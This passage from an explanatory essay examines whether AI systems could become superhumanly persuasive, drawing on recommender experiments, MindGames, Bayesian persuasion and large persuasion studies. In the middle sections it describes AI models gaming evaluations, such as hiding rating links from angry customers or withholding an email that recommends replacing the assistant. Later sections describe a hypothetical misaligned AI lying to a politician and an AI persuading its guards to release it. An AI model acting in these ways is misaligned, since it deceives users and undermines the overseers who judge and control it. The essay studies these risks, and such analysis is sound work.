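So over many rounds, the distorted prediction is better whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. An ordinary learner doesn't learn to make it, because it adjusts to the current round's error, which the distortion raises by 0.25 with no benefit in that round.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*. Many learners train in parallel, and the method regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly varies the learners' settings, such as how fast they learn. A learner that happens to make the distorted prediction gets easier numbers to predict, so it ranks higher and is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the distorted prediction, although the error measure hadn't changed and none of them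 had planned ahead.

Selection among copies isn't the only way this can happen. In another test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. If it defected, it gained half a point at once but lost a full point in the next round, and the researchers set it to count only the current reward. Most ordinary agents defected, as intended. But Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though there were no copies to select among. An agent that has been cooperating usually cooperates again, so it credits its current move with rewards that its previous move produced.

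The third experiment simulated a news site. Its recommender was like the earlier click-counting algorithm, except that it was scored on how accurately it predicted which article a user would click. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and showing them things that didn't interest them made them less likely to return. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by learning what its users liked, or by making them more predictable.

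Krueger and colleagues trained the same recommender with and without population-based training. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Some drift occurred in both versions because the researchers built it into the simulation. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from changing its users.

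The users here were a few lines of code whose preference for whatever they were shown always increased, and the recommender picked articles instead of making arguments, so we can learn little about real people from the size of the effect. The mechanism doesn't depend on these details, though. A company that tests many versions of a chatbot on its users and keeps the ones with the best metrics is also selecting among learners. If some versions get better metrics by changing users' expectations, the company may select for that without noticing.

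### Predicting the next word

Language models begin with an objective that looks even further from people than chess does. During training, a model reads a text and at each point assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts fragments of words.) Its error is

$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word that actually came next. The error is small when the model gave the actual words high probabilities. The formula doesn't care whether the words come from a love letter or a parts catalogue.

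The text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next. Influencing people more effectively wouldn't lower its error, so the incentive to do so is absent rather than hidden, in the terms of Krueger and colleagues. The objective gives the model no more reason to persuade anyone than self-play gives a chess engine.

A chess program doesn't need to represent people because a chess position contains none, whereas much of a language model's training text was written by people to each other. Suppose the training data include a tenant's email asking for the return of a deposit, followed by the landlord's reply. A model that ignores the tone of the request might give a friendly and an unfriendly opening to the reply equal probability, for a loss of 1 bit at that point. If the tone and the facts let it put 90% on one opening, and it is right 90% of the time, its average loss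 falls to about 0.47 bits. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting how the landlord will react.

This supports the view that social skill is part of the task. The objective directly rewards predicting the landlord's reply, and a model that couldn't anticipate reactions would score worse on every argument, negotiation and complaint in the data. Tracking the other side's beliefs also helps a model predict the sender, because a good negotiator chooses her next sentence with those beliefs in mind.

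But social skill, as defined earlier, also includes using a prediction to get the response one wants, and next-word training never scores a response to anything the model has written. A tenant's letter is equally good training material whether it got the deposit back or annoyed the landlord. If the tenant wrote clumsily, the model lowers its error by predicting clumsy sentences, and predicting better ones would raise it. On this view, persuasive ability is a side effect of training, which the model picks up from skilled writers just as it picks up bad arguments from unskilled ones.

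Reading the tone also saves little in the example, about half a bit on one choice in an email that may run to hundreds of words. Spelling, grammar and facts account for much of the rest. Because the objective rewards accurate predictions of people however the model makes them, a model can sometimes save the half bit in a simpler way, without representing anybody's feelings. If landlords who refuse usually begin with the same stock phrase, it may learn only the phrase and the situations in which it occurs.

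So the task involves predicting reactions but not getting a desired one, though a programmer could use the model for that without further training. The programmer could have the model write ten versions of the tenant's email and predict the landlord's reply to each, then send the version with the most promising predicted reply. Likewise, a program that predicts human chess mistakes isn't designed to beat anyone, but an engine can use its predictions to choose positions where a person will probably go wrong. How well the email method works depends on whether the predictions hold for messages unlike those in the data, and landlords may react differently if they suspect that a machine wrote the email.

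The argument that the incentive is absent also depends on the text staying independent of the model. After release, people read a model's output and write things that may end up in the training data of later models, so one model's output can affect another model's score. Ordinary training wouldn't reward this influence, because each run uses fixed text. Repeated selection among models might, if developers kept whichever ones did best on text that earlier versions had influenced. That would resemble population-based training, but with a far weaker link between a model's behaviour and its later score.

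### The score in training and the goal afterwards

A model is scored on its next-word error only during training. When a company later uses the model as an agent, any goal it pursues must come from another source. In the Palisade experiment, the goal of winning came from the researchers' instruction, so the narrowness of next-word prediction did not limit what o1-preview would do to win.

A chess engine's behaviour is tied more closely to its objective than a language model's is. The engine's programmers wrote a search procedure that picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, and it runs in every game. A language model has no such procedure written into it. *Post-training*, the stage after it has learned to predict text, may reward it for finishing tasks or pleasing users, and this can leave it with goals of its own. But the reward only determines which behaviour training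 strengthens, not what the system will aim for in situations that never came up in training.

The coding agent shows why this matters for persuasion. Suppose its developers train it on projects where a reviewer approves every change that passes the tests. An agent that learned to aim for passing tests would earn the same score as one that learned to aim for approval, so the developers could not tell from the training scores which one they had built. But in a project where the reviewer uses her own judgement, the agent aiming for approval would have a reason to win her over, while the other would have no reason to write to her once the tests pass.

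A third agent might have learned no goal, only habits that worked in training. So an agent can learn a goal that is wider or narrower than the objective, or no goal.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer some evidence that training affects behaviour well outside the tasks it rewards. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test is whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant. Leaving out the link or holding back that message would control what reaches the people who judge the system, without persuading them of anything.

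One study compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for the results it reaches. The training data included mathematics and coding problems. In every pair, the later model exploited loopholes more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Part of the increase reflects capability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the rest comes from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. The answer would matter to the reviewer, because a model that has learned to look for whatever decides its score may find that she decides it and try to influence her, while one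 that has only learned to exploit faulty tests will leave her alone.

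## Does general intelligence bring persuasive skill with it?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to gain influence over the world, and he calls great skill at any of them a "superpower". One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to recruit supporters or to persuade the people guarding it to let it out. The others are strategy, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving the AI's own intelligence. Bostrom argues that an AI that started out unable to manipulate people could still learn to, because a system good enough at making itself smarter can acquire the other five skills.

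Writers on AI safety forums have since suggested that a system might persuade people by predicting the effect of each possible message and choosing among them accordingly, as in the example of the ten drafts of a tenant's email. If it could simulate the person accurately, it could try a thousand arguments on the simulation first. Persuasion would then be a matter of prediction and search, and a more intelligent system should be better at both.

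A simple model shows how much each would help. Suppose a persuader drafts $n$ messages and sends the one with the highest predicted effect. If the real effects and the prediction errors both follow normal distributions, the chosen message beats an average one by

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\,\rho\,m_n.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the messages differ in their real effect, $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real effects, and $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $m_n$ is about 1.5 for ten drafts and 3.2 for a thousand. If $\sigma$ is 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, a persuader whose predictions correlate 0.5 with the real effects gains 1.5 points from ten drafts and 3.2 from a thousand. With a correlation of 0.9, the gains are 2.8 and 5.8.

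So producing a hundred times as many drafts only roughly doubles the gain. Search achieves nothing if the predictions are worthless, and little if all messages work about equally well, even when the predictions are perfect. Most objections to the argument amount to claims that $\rho$ or $\sigma$ is small.

### Predicting people without practising on them

Language models get very little practice at influencing people, because next-word training never tests them on how people reply to their own messages. Even a very advanced model could therefore have poor social skills, since predicting what follows a message in a text is different from predicting what would follow if the model sent that message itself.

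Suppose tenants email their landlords to get a deposit back, and the landlords decide purely on the contract, which the emails don't quote. Half of the tenants have a strong contract. They write politely 80% of the time and get the deposit back 90% of the time, whatever their tone. The other half have a weak contract. They write politely 20% of the time and get the deposit back 30% of the time, again whatever their tone. In the data, polite emails succeed 78% of the time and rude ones 42%. A model that learns these rates predicts as well as anyone could from tone alone, but a tenant who follows its advice and rewrites a rude email politely gains nothing. A model that could send polite and rude emails at random would soon learn that tone has no effect.

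Developers could pay large numbers of people for such practice, which would be expensive, or let models practise on other models, which may not react as people do. Developers also have records of chatbot conversations in which users changed their minds, and could use them for reinforcement learning.

The objection could fail in two ways. General intelligence might produce social skill with little practice, as it seems to produce some other skills. Or an AI might persuade people without much social skill, by telling them things they don't know.

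### What the MindGames experiments found

The game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* tests both possibilities to some extent. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which may raise or lower three things, such as the safety of language models or the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects and can't lie. It wants the target to choose, say, proposal A, but the target doesn't know four of the effects and starts out preferring C. The target switches to A if the persuader discloses the right two, but chooses B if told all four.

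In the easier version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the harder one it has to find out by asking. The target is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information and always picks the proposal that best fits its values given what it knows, so charm has no effect on it.

In the harder version, human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded about 18% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. In the easier version, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and humans 22%. The model did poorly in the harder version because it asked too few questions. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview typically revealed two or more facts in its first message, before it had learned what the target wanted.

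In the easier version, GPT-4o and two Llama models succeeded at most 20% of the time, while DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model like o1-preview, succeeded around 70% of the time. In the harder version, they all did about as badly as o1-preview. Better reasoning helped a model work out what to say when it already knew the other person's state of mind, but didn't lead it to find that out when it didn't know.

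The gap may be due more to a missing habit than a missing ability, so a little practice might close much of it. When the researchers showed o1-preview one successful game, it succeeded 60% of the time in the harder version. When they made it choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at every turn, it succeeded 80% of the time. Hinting that it could ask questions didn't help. The researchers ran only 20 games of each variant, so these figures are rough.

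The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model. o3 succeeded in 6% of the harder games and 65% of the easier ones. In the harder games it did ask questions, averaging 4.7 per game against 6.1 for human persuaders, but it disclosed about twice as many facts and so risked telling the target too much. The researchers then replaced the program that acted as the target with people, some playing a role with assigned values and others acting on their own.

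| Listener | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | must ask | 6% | 29% |
| Program | can see | 65% | 22% |
| Person in a role | must ask | 51% | 34% |
| Person in a role | can see | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | must ask | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | can see | 94% | 54% |

With human listeners, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its leads in the "must ask" games could have been due to chance. It asked people very little when it couldn't see their minds. In the role-play version, it averaged 0.4 questions per game and disclosed more than four facts. People often told it what they wanted without being asked, and they responded to things the program would have ignored. Given the same disclosures, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those role-play games.

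o3 didn't necessarily fool the listeners. In 19% of the role-play games, the listener chose better than the program would have from the same information, and the listener never chose worse. When the program rated two proposals equally, it kept its first choice, while people sometimes went along with the persuader, which could leave both listener and persuader better off.

The samples are small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers excluded 182 of the 413 role-play games because the listener's first choice didn't match the assigned values. o3 dates from April 2025, and neither study tested a model released in 2026. Within these limits, the results support the practice objection on social skill, but they also suggest that lacking this skill matters little when a persuader faces ordinary, forthcoming listeners. It would probably matter more with a negotiator or a security guard,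 who has reason to give nothing away.

### Practising on a simulated listener

If language models could stand in for people, a persuader could practice without human listeners. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested language models as simulated listeners and found them poor substitutes. One of their persuaders only repeated that the proposition under discussion was true, or that it was false. On average, this changed the simulated listeners' beliefs more than arguments written by GPT-5 did. For example, when the topic was whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, one listener's belief went from 0.03 to 0.92 after repetition but stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments.

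Moore and colleagues then ranked this persuader against five advanced language models. It came second with an ordinary simulated listener and first with one given a map of related beliefs. It came last with a listener they designed themselves, which keeps explicit probabilities for a set of connected beliefs and updates them by rule. A system that practised on the ordinary simulation could therefore learn to repeat itself. In the formula, more drafts would keep raising the predicted effect, but much of the increase would come from the simulation's errors.

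A more generally intelligent AI might solve this by simulating listeners better. Moore and colleagues ran the simulated listeners without step-by-step reasoning, so more capable set-ups may do better. But a simulation that seems human may still predict particular people badly. A language model acting as judge gave the new simulated listener 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulation. Yet its average error in predicting individual people's final beliefs about one proposition was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary simulation's 0.145. Predicting from another person who had started with similar beliefs gave a slightly larger error of 0.151. Whether an argument persuades someone may depend partly on things their stated beliefs don't reveal.

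### Whether intelligence is one quantity

MindGames separates two abilities that would normally both count as social skill, and the models had only one of them. The psychologist Pinker (2026) makes a broader objection of this kind in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, where he argues that forecasts of superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to AI. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can only learn about the world by observation and experiment. The point about experiment resembles the practice objection. If a system has to try things on people to learn how they respond, it can't replace those trials by thinking harder.

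Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger to whom Pinker addressed the letter, replied in a letter of his own that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires nothing more. Abilities also tend to go together. Psychologists have found a general factor of intelligence in people and something similar in rats and primates. For AI models, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. He compares Pinker's objection to a joke paper arguing that machines can't be bigger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

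If abilities rise together, persuasion should rise with them, but the benchmarks Alexander mentions, which range from grammar and trivia to software engineering, don't include persuasion. A strong general factor also doesn't guarantee that every skill follows it closely. In the harder version of MindGames, for example, models with very different reasoning abilities did about equally badly. We can call a cruise ship bigger than a person without choosing a dimension because it is longer, wider and taller, but persuasion is only one dimension of ability.

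Alexander accepts that AI is currently better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects it to overtake people even at its weak points if it keeps improving. This seems reasonable in the long run, but it doesn't tell us when AI will overtake people at any particular skill. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that also rejects a single linear scale, warns against inferring broad ability from excellent results on one type of task, or a lack of outstanding general intelligence from failure at something that looks easy. By this reasoning, we shouldn't infer that a model is persuasive because it is good at mathematics, or that o3 is unintelligent because it did poorly in the harder version of MindGames.

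### Evolution's head start

People who could win allies and mates probably left more descendants, so natural selection has been improving human persuasion for a very long time. Selection for the ability to prove theorems was much weaker. People may therefore be close to the best possible persuaders but far from the best possible mathematicians. If so, AI should surpass them at mathematics and programming well before it surpasses them at persuasion.

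But selection worked on listeners too, since being talked into a bad decision could harm them. As a result, humans evolved both to persuade other humans and to guard against being persuaded by them. Some of those defences are poorly suited to an AI. A long, careful reply from a stranger used to be a modest reason for trust, because it suggested that the stranger had made an effort. A language model can write one to everybody with almost no effort from anyone.

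Language models also learn from text by people who had all the advantages that evolution gave them, so they can imitate a good deal of human persuasion without rediscovering it. Evolution shaped the human ability to talk too, yet models became fluent. The objection is stronger against the claim that AI will go far beyond the best human persuaders, because imitation alone won't take it there.

Human persuasion also involves more than words. Cult leaders isolate their followers and put social pressure on them, and a speaker's size, voice and standing all affect how people respond to him. A text-only model has none of this. AI systems can generate voices and video, but they can't yet meet someone in person. The objection therefore applies least to written persuasion and most to influence that depends on physical presence.

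### A low ceiling

Sceptics of superhuman persuasion suspect that persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can't do much that a sensible child can't, than like chess, where a few players can beat almost everyone else. Famous politicians usually rise to power once, in one country, which suggests that they were the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mostly on people who are willing. Above a fairly low level of skill, a salesperson's results may depend mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. People who notice a new trick also become suspicious and warn each other, whereas a flaw in a program stays there until somebody fixes it.

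In the earlier formula, this means that $\sigma$ is small and shrinks as a method becomes familiar. The best reply distinguishes broadcasts from conversations. Suppose the part of a message's effect that all listeners share has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the part that varies by listener has one of 2 points. Someone giving a speech to a million people can exploit only the shared part. Someone in a private conversation can exploit both, which together have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the possible gain more than doubles. Human persuaders can do this too, but only with as many people as they have time to get to know.

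If success does depend on the number of attempts, this hardly limits an AI. A system that talks to a million people and persuades one in a thousand to do something unusual has persuaded a thousand people. This result comes from scale, so it doesn't support the argument that general intelligence brings persuasive skill, but it would make a low ceiling on that skill less reassuring.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* answers the point about resistance differently. It argues that people should picture an adviser who has been right so often that ignoring its advice would be foolish, instead of a salesman. In its main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime aide is secretly undermining him. The politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which cost his state $40 million.

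The AI's record affects how much its warning should persuade the politician. Suppose he thinks there is a 2% chance that the aide is disloyal, and that the AI would notice disloyalty 90% of the time. If he believes the AI raises false alarms about 10% of loyal aides, its warning should raise his estimate to about 16%. If he believes the false alarm rate is only 1%, the same warning should raise it to about 65%. An AI that lies once in a thousand claims keeps nearly all of that credibility.

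On this account, general intelligence makes a system persuasive even if it has no particular social skill, because people come to trust a system that is often right. The politician believes what the system tells him about his aide because it was right about the budget. Similarly, a reviewer who has accepted two hundred good patches from a coding agent will probably read the next one less carefully.

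The example assumes that the AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely, that nobody has taken precautions, and that rival systems don't expose the lie. The essay doesn't predict that such an AI could convince people of absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3. It also counts an AI's control over what people see as part of its persuasive power. An AI that summarises the politician's correspondence can present the counterarguments badly or leave them out. An adviser without that access would have to rely on its reputation.

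### The most that a careful listener will concede

The politician in the calculation reasons correctly from his beliefs about the AI. If those beliefs are also true, there is a limit to how often any adviser can persuade him. Kamenica and Gentzkow derived a limit of this kind in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge knows this. He convicts if he thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. She chooses how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and which witnesses to question. But she has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how she investigated.

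If she doesn't investigate, the judge convicts nobody, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If her investigation reveals the truth in every case, he convicts the 30% who are guilty. She can do better with a less accurate one. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant, and also each innocent one with probability $x$. After an incriminating result, the judge's belief in guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}.$$

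This is at least 0.5 as long as $x$ is no more than $3/7$. At $x = 3/7$ he convicts in

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

of all cases. He convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent, and half of those he convicts did nothing wrong.

No other investigation gets more. A judge who reasons correctly can't expect an investigation to raise his belief on average, so his beliefs across all cases must average 0.3. If he convicts in a share $q$ of cases, his belief in each of them is at least 0.5, and in the rest it is at least zero. So $0.5q$ can't exceed 0.3, and $q$ can't exceed 0.6. For a starting belief $p$ and a threshold $t$ above it, the limit is

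$$q \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

A superintelligent prosecutor could also get at most the same 60% of defendants convicted. Intelligence might help her find the best investigation in a more complicated case, but she still couldn't exceed the limit. The best investigation does get twice as many convictions as full disclosure, without a single false statement. If the judge demanded a probability of 0.9, he would convict at most a third of defendants. A coding agent that picks which tests to run on its own patches is in the same position as the prosecutor if the reviewer knows which tests it picked.

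The limit depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them doesn't always help the persuader. If the prosecutor could report whatever she liked, the judge would learn nothing from her and would convict nobody. She needs his trust to get a conviction rate close to 60%, which is one reason a reputation for accuracy is so valuable to a persuader.

A judge who makes mistakes gives her more room:

- He may misjudge how she selected the evidence. Suppose he thinks that her tests incriminate only 10% of innocent defendants, when in fact they incriminate everyone. His belief after each result is about 0.81, and he convicts every time. The program in MindGames has a similar weakness, since it never asks why the persuader has left something out.
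- He may count the same evidence twice. Testimony that is twice as likely if the defendant is guilty raises his belief from 0.30 to 0.46, which isn't enough. If it reaches him through two sources that he takes to be independent, he ends up at 0.63 and convicts. The politician's AI has this advantage when a think-tank report and a staff memo both trace back to it.
- He may change his mind about what matters. If the prosecutor convinces him that letting a criminal go is worse than he had thought, so that he convicts at 0.4, her limit rises to 75%.

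Intelligence can help a persuader when the listener makes reasoning mistakes, because a smarter persuader can work out which mistakes that particular person makes. Its value to a persuader therefore depends partly on how well the listener reasons and how much the listener knows about where the evidence came from.

### Persuading people by finding them better deals

A judge deciding a verdict can only convict or acquit, but outside the courtroom a persuader can often offer people something new. The easiest way to get someone to do something may be to find a version of it that benefits them and show them that it does. One argument for expecting superhuman persuasion starts from this idea and compares a persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys from anyone who wants to sell, sells to anyone who wants to buy, and keeps a small margin.

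The main example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate, which Robert Caro describes in *Master of the Senate*. The post carried almost no formal power. Senators held 203 committee seats, assigned largely by seniority, and many would have preferred a different one. Johnson learned which seats senators wanted and arranged exchanges that gave them seats they valued more. This gained him influence, although many senators disliked and distrusted him.

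An AI could keep track of far more people and possible trades than Johnson could, and explain to each person truthfully why a deal was good for them. Being willing to exaggerate or lie as well could only give it more options, so it could be at least as persuasive as honest methods allow. Honest persuasion alone could be dangerous, because each person might gain from their own deal even though all of them would prefer that the AI not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose that gain and do little to stop the others from accepting.

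Critics reply that honest persuasion is often weak. Public health campaigns truthfully tell people that exercise is good for them, with modest results, while fad diets spread easily. Defenders answer that many people prefer comfort now to health in thirty years, so the campaigns offer a trade these people don't want. That explanation is fair, but it also shows that the lower bound on persuasiveness varies by request. It is high when a mutually beneficial deal exists and close to zero otherwise. Competition would lower it further, since rival AIs could offer better terms.

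Johnson also had to find out what each senator wanted before he could trade. A system that could see everyone's preferences, as the models could in the easier version of MindGames, would be well placed to trade as he did. In the harder version, where the target volunteered nothing, neither o1-preview nor o3 did reliably better than chance.

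## What in their training makes language models persuasive?

If persuasive skill is a side effect of general training, models should become more persuasive as developers scale up that training, even if nobody trains them to persuade. Developers can scale it up by using a larger model, with more *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside it), or more text. Both require more *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the skill comes mostly from training or instructions aimed at persuasion, compute should matter less than what developers do after general training.

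The 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes early evidence for the side-effect view. In one experiment, arguments written by Claude 3 changed opinions nearly as much as human arguments did, while those by the compact Claude Instant 1.2 had much less effect. But the newer model differs from the older one in many ways besides size, so this comparison can't show why its arguments were more persuasive.

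### Larger models and single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tuned 22 openly available models, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers. This kept the later stages of their training the same. The study also included two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote 30 messages of about 200 words, three for each of ten US policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college.

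In April and May 2024, nearly 26,000 American adults rated their agreement with one of the positions. Some first read a message written by a model or a person, while a control group read nothing. Such experiments report persuasion in percentage points (pp), the average difference in agreement between readers and the control group on a scale from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77pp. Each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26pp, which works out at

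$$1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.9$$

pp for every tenfold increase in parameters. Returns diminish because each step of 2.9pp requires a model ten times larger than the last. Qwen1.5-7B, with seven billion parameters, did about as well as the two commercial models, which the researchers assume have at least 300 billion.

Much of the advantage of larger models may come from more reliably writing legible messages that stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one mark for each of these three qualities. Models that averaged two marks or fewer persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for these marks, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict it either.

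The commercial models already had full marks for coherence, so if coherence explains why larger models were more persuasive, even larger models have little left to gain from it. The researchers warn that the coherence scores may be a proxy for something they didn't measure. Larger models also scored higher on coherence, so adjusting for it makes it hard to detect any finer skill that comes with size.

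These results support a modest version of the side-effect claim. General training teaches a model to write a coherent argument for whichever side it has to defend, and such an argument persuades some people. The results give much less evidence that more capable models keep finding better arguments, although 200 words may leave them little room to do so.

### Larger models in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports larger experiments in which models had more opportunity to persuade. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in the experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position and explained their view. Most then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, before rating the position again. The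 average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The models persuaded people more in conversation than with a single 200-word message, by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5.

To measure the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line,

$$E = a + b \log_{10} C,$$

where $E$ is the persuasive effect, $C$ is the compute used to train the model before any later tuning, and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Across 17 models, $b$ was 1.59pp, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. For the open models, all of which the researchers had tuned on the same ordinary conversations, it was 1.83pp. For models that came with their developers' own post-training it was only 0.32pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data can't tell us whether the bigger commercial models were more persuasive at all.

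In both studies, each tenfold increase in scale adds a roughly constant amount of persuasiveness, although their titles may suggest that they disagree about scale. The increase is larger in the study of single messages, perhaps because it included much smaller models, some of which could barely write a coherent paragraph.

Factors other than scale also matter a lot. Two versions of GPT-4o were about equal in scale but had different post-training. The August 2024 version moved people by 8.62pp and the March 2025 version by 11.76pp. A direct comparison put the gap at 3.50pp. The later version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51pp) and Grok-3 (9.05pp), which used about 5 and 12 times as much compute, respectively, according to outside estimates. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its post-training for outsiders to tell what caused the increase or whether anyone intended it.

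### Choosing the reply that works

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Their first method was *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on chosen examples so that it imitates them. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added 0.26pp, which could easily be due to chance.

The second method used a *reward model*, a model that scores another model's output. Developers often use such scores to retrain the model that produced the output, but here they served only to choose between replies. The procedure had three steps:

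1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

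This is the same method used for the tenant's ten drafts, with a predictor trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people. It gave the open models the practice data that next-word training lacks.

The reward model added 2.32pp to the persuasiveness of two open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. The smaller model's persuasiveness rose from about 6pp to about 9pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63pp on average.

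The earlier formula for choosing among drafts, $\text{gain} = \sigma\rho m_n$, gives a rough idea of the difference. For 12 drafts, $m_n$ is about 1.6, so if we treat a whole conversation as one choice, a gain of 2.32pp implies that $\sigma\rho$ was about 1.4pp. In the last experiment, commercial models wrote 20 drafts per turn and gained 0.80pp, which implies about 0.4pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily post-trained models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. That would make $\sigma$ small. The reward model may also have been worse at predicting which of their replies would work, which would lower $\rho$.

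The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that people can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The experiment supports this less directly than the quote implies. Fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations did little. The small model caught up with GPT-4o when a version of GPT-4o picked its replies, so a large model took part in every turn. Someone running the small model on a laptop would still need a reward model that predicts people's reactions well, and it is unclear whether a small one would be good enough.

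### Facts, true and false

Instructions made nearly as much difference as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. People moved by 8.34pp when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.60pp (27% more) when it was told to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two approaches from research on human campaigning did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: deep canvassing, where the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which appeals to values the other person already holds. In MindGames, o3 also did well with human listeners by telling them a lot and asking them little.

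Knowing more about the listener helped only slightly. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning it on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. These methods added 0.43pp on average, and none added more than 1pp. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either tailoring or interaction. The much larger British experiments also found that tailoring matters little, but they did find an advantage for interaction.

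This weakens the argument that private conversation makes greater persuasion possible by letting a persuader exploit whatever works on one listener. Conversation did increase persuasion, but perhaps mostly because a model can present more evidence in seven turns than in 200 words.

To test the role of evidence, the researchers had GPT-4o count every checkable claim. Its counts on a sample of messages correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

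The number of claims probably explains only part of a model's persuasiveness. For the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30pp each would account for about 0.35pp of the 2.32pp gain. Much of the rest may come from which claims the replies made or how they worded them. The researchers also varied the instructions, not the claims themselves, and a model told to use evidence may sound more confident or keep to the point better as well.

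Many of the claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

- When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- That version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the August 2024 version.
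- The reward model lowered the share by 2.2 points for the open models. Nothing in its score referred to truth, only to how far people's opinions moved.

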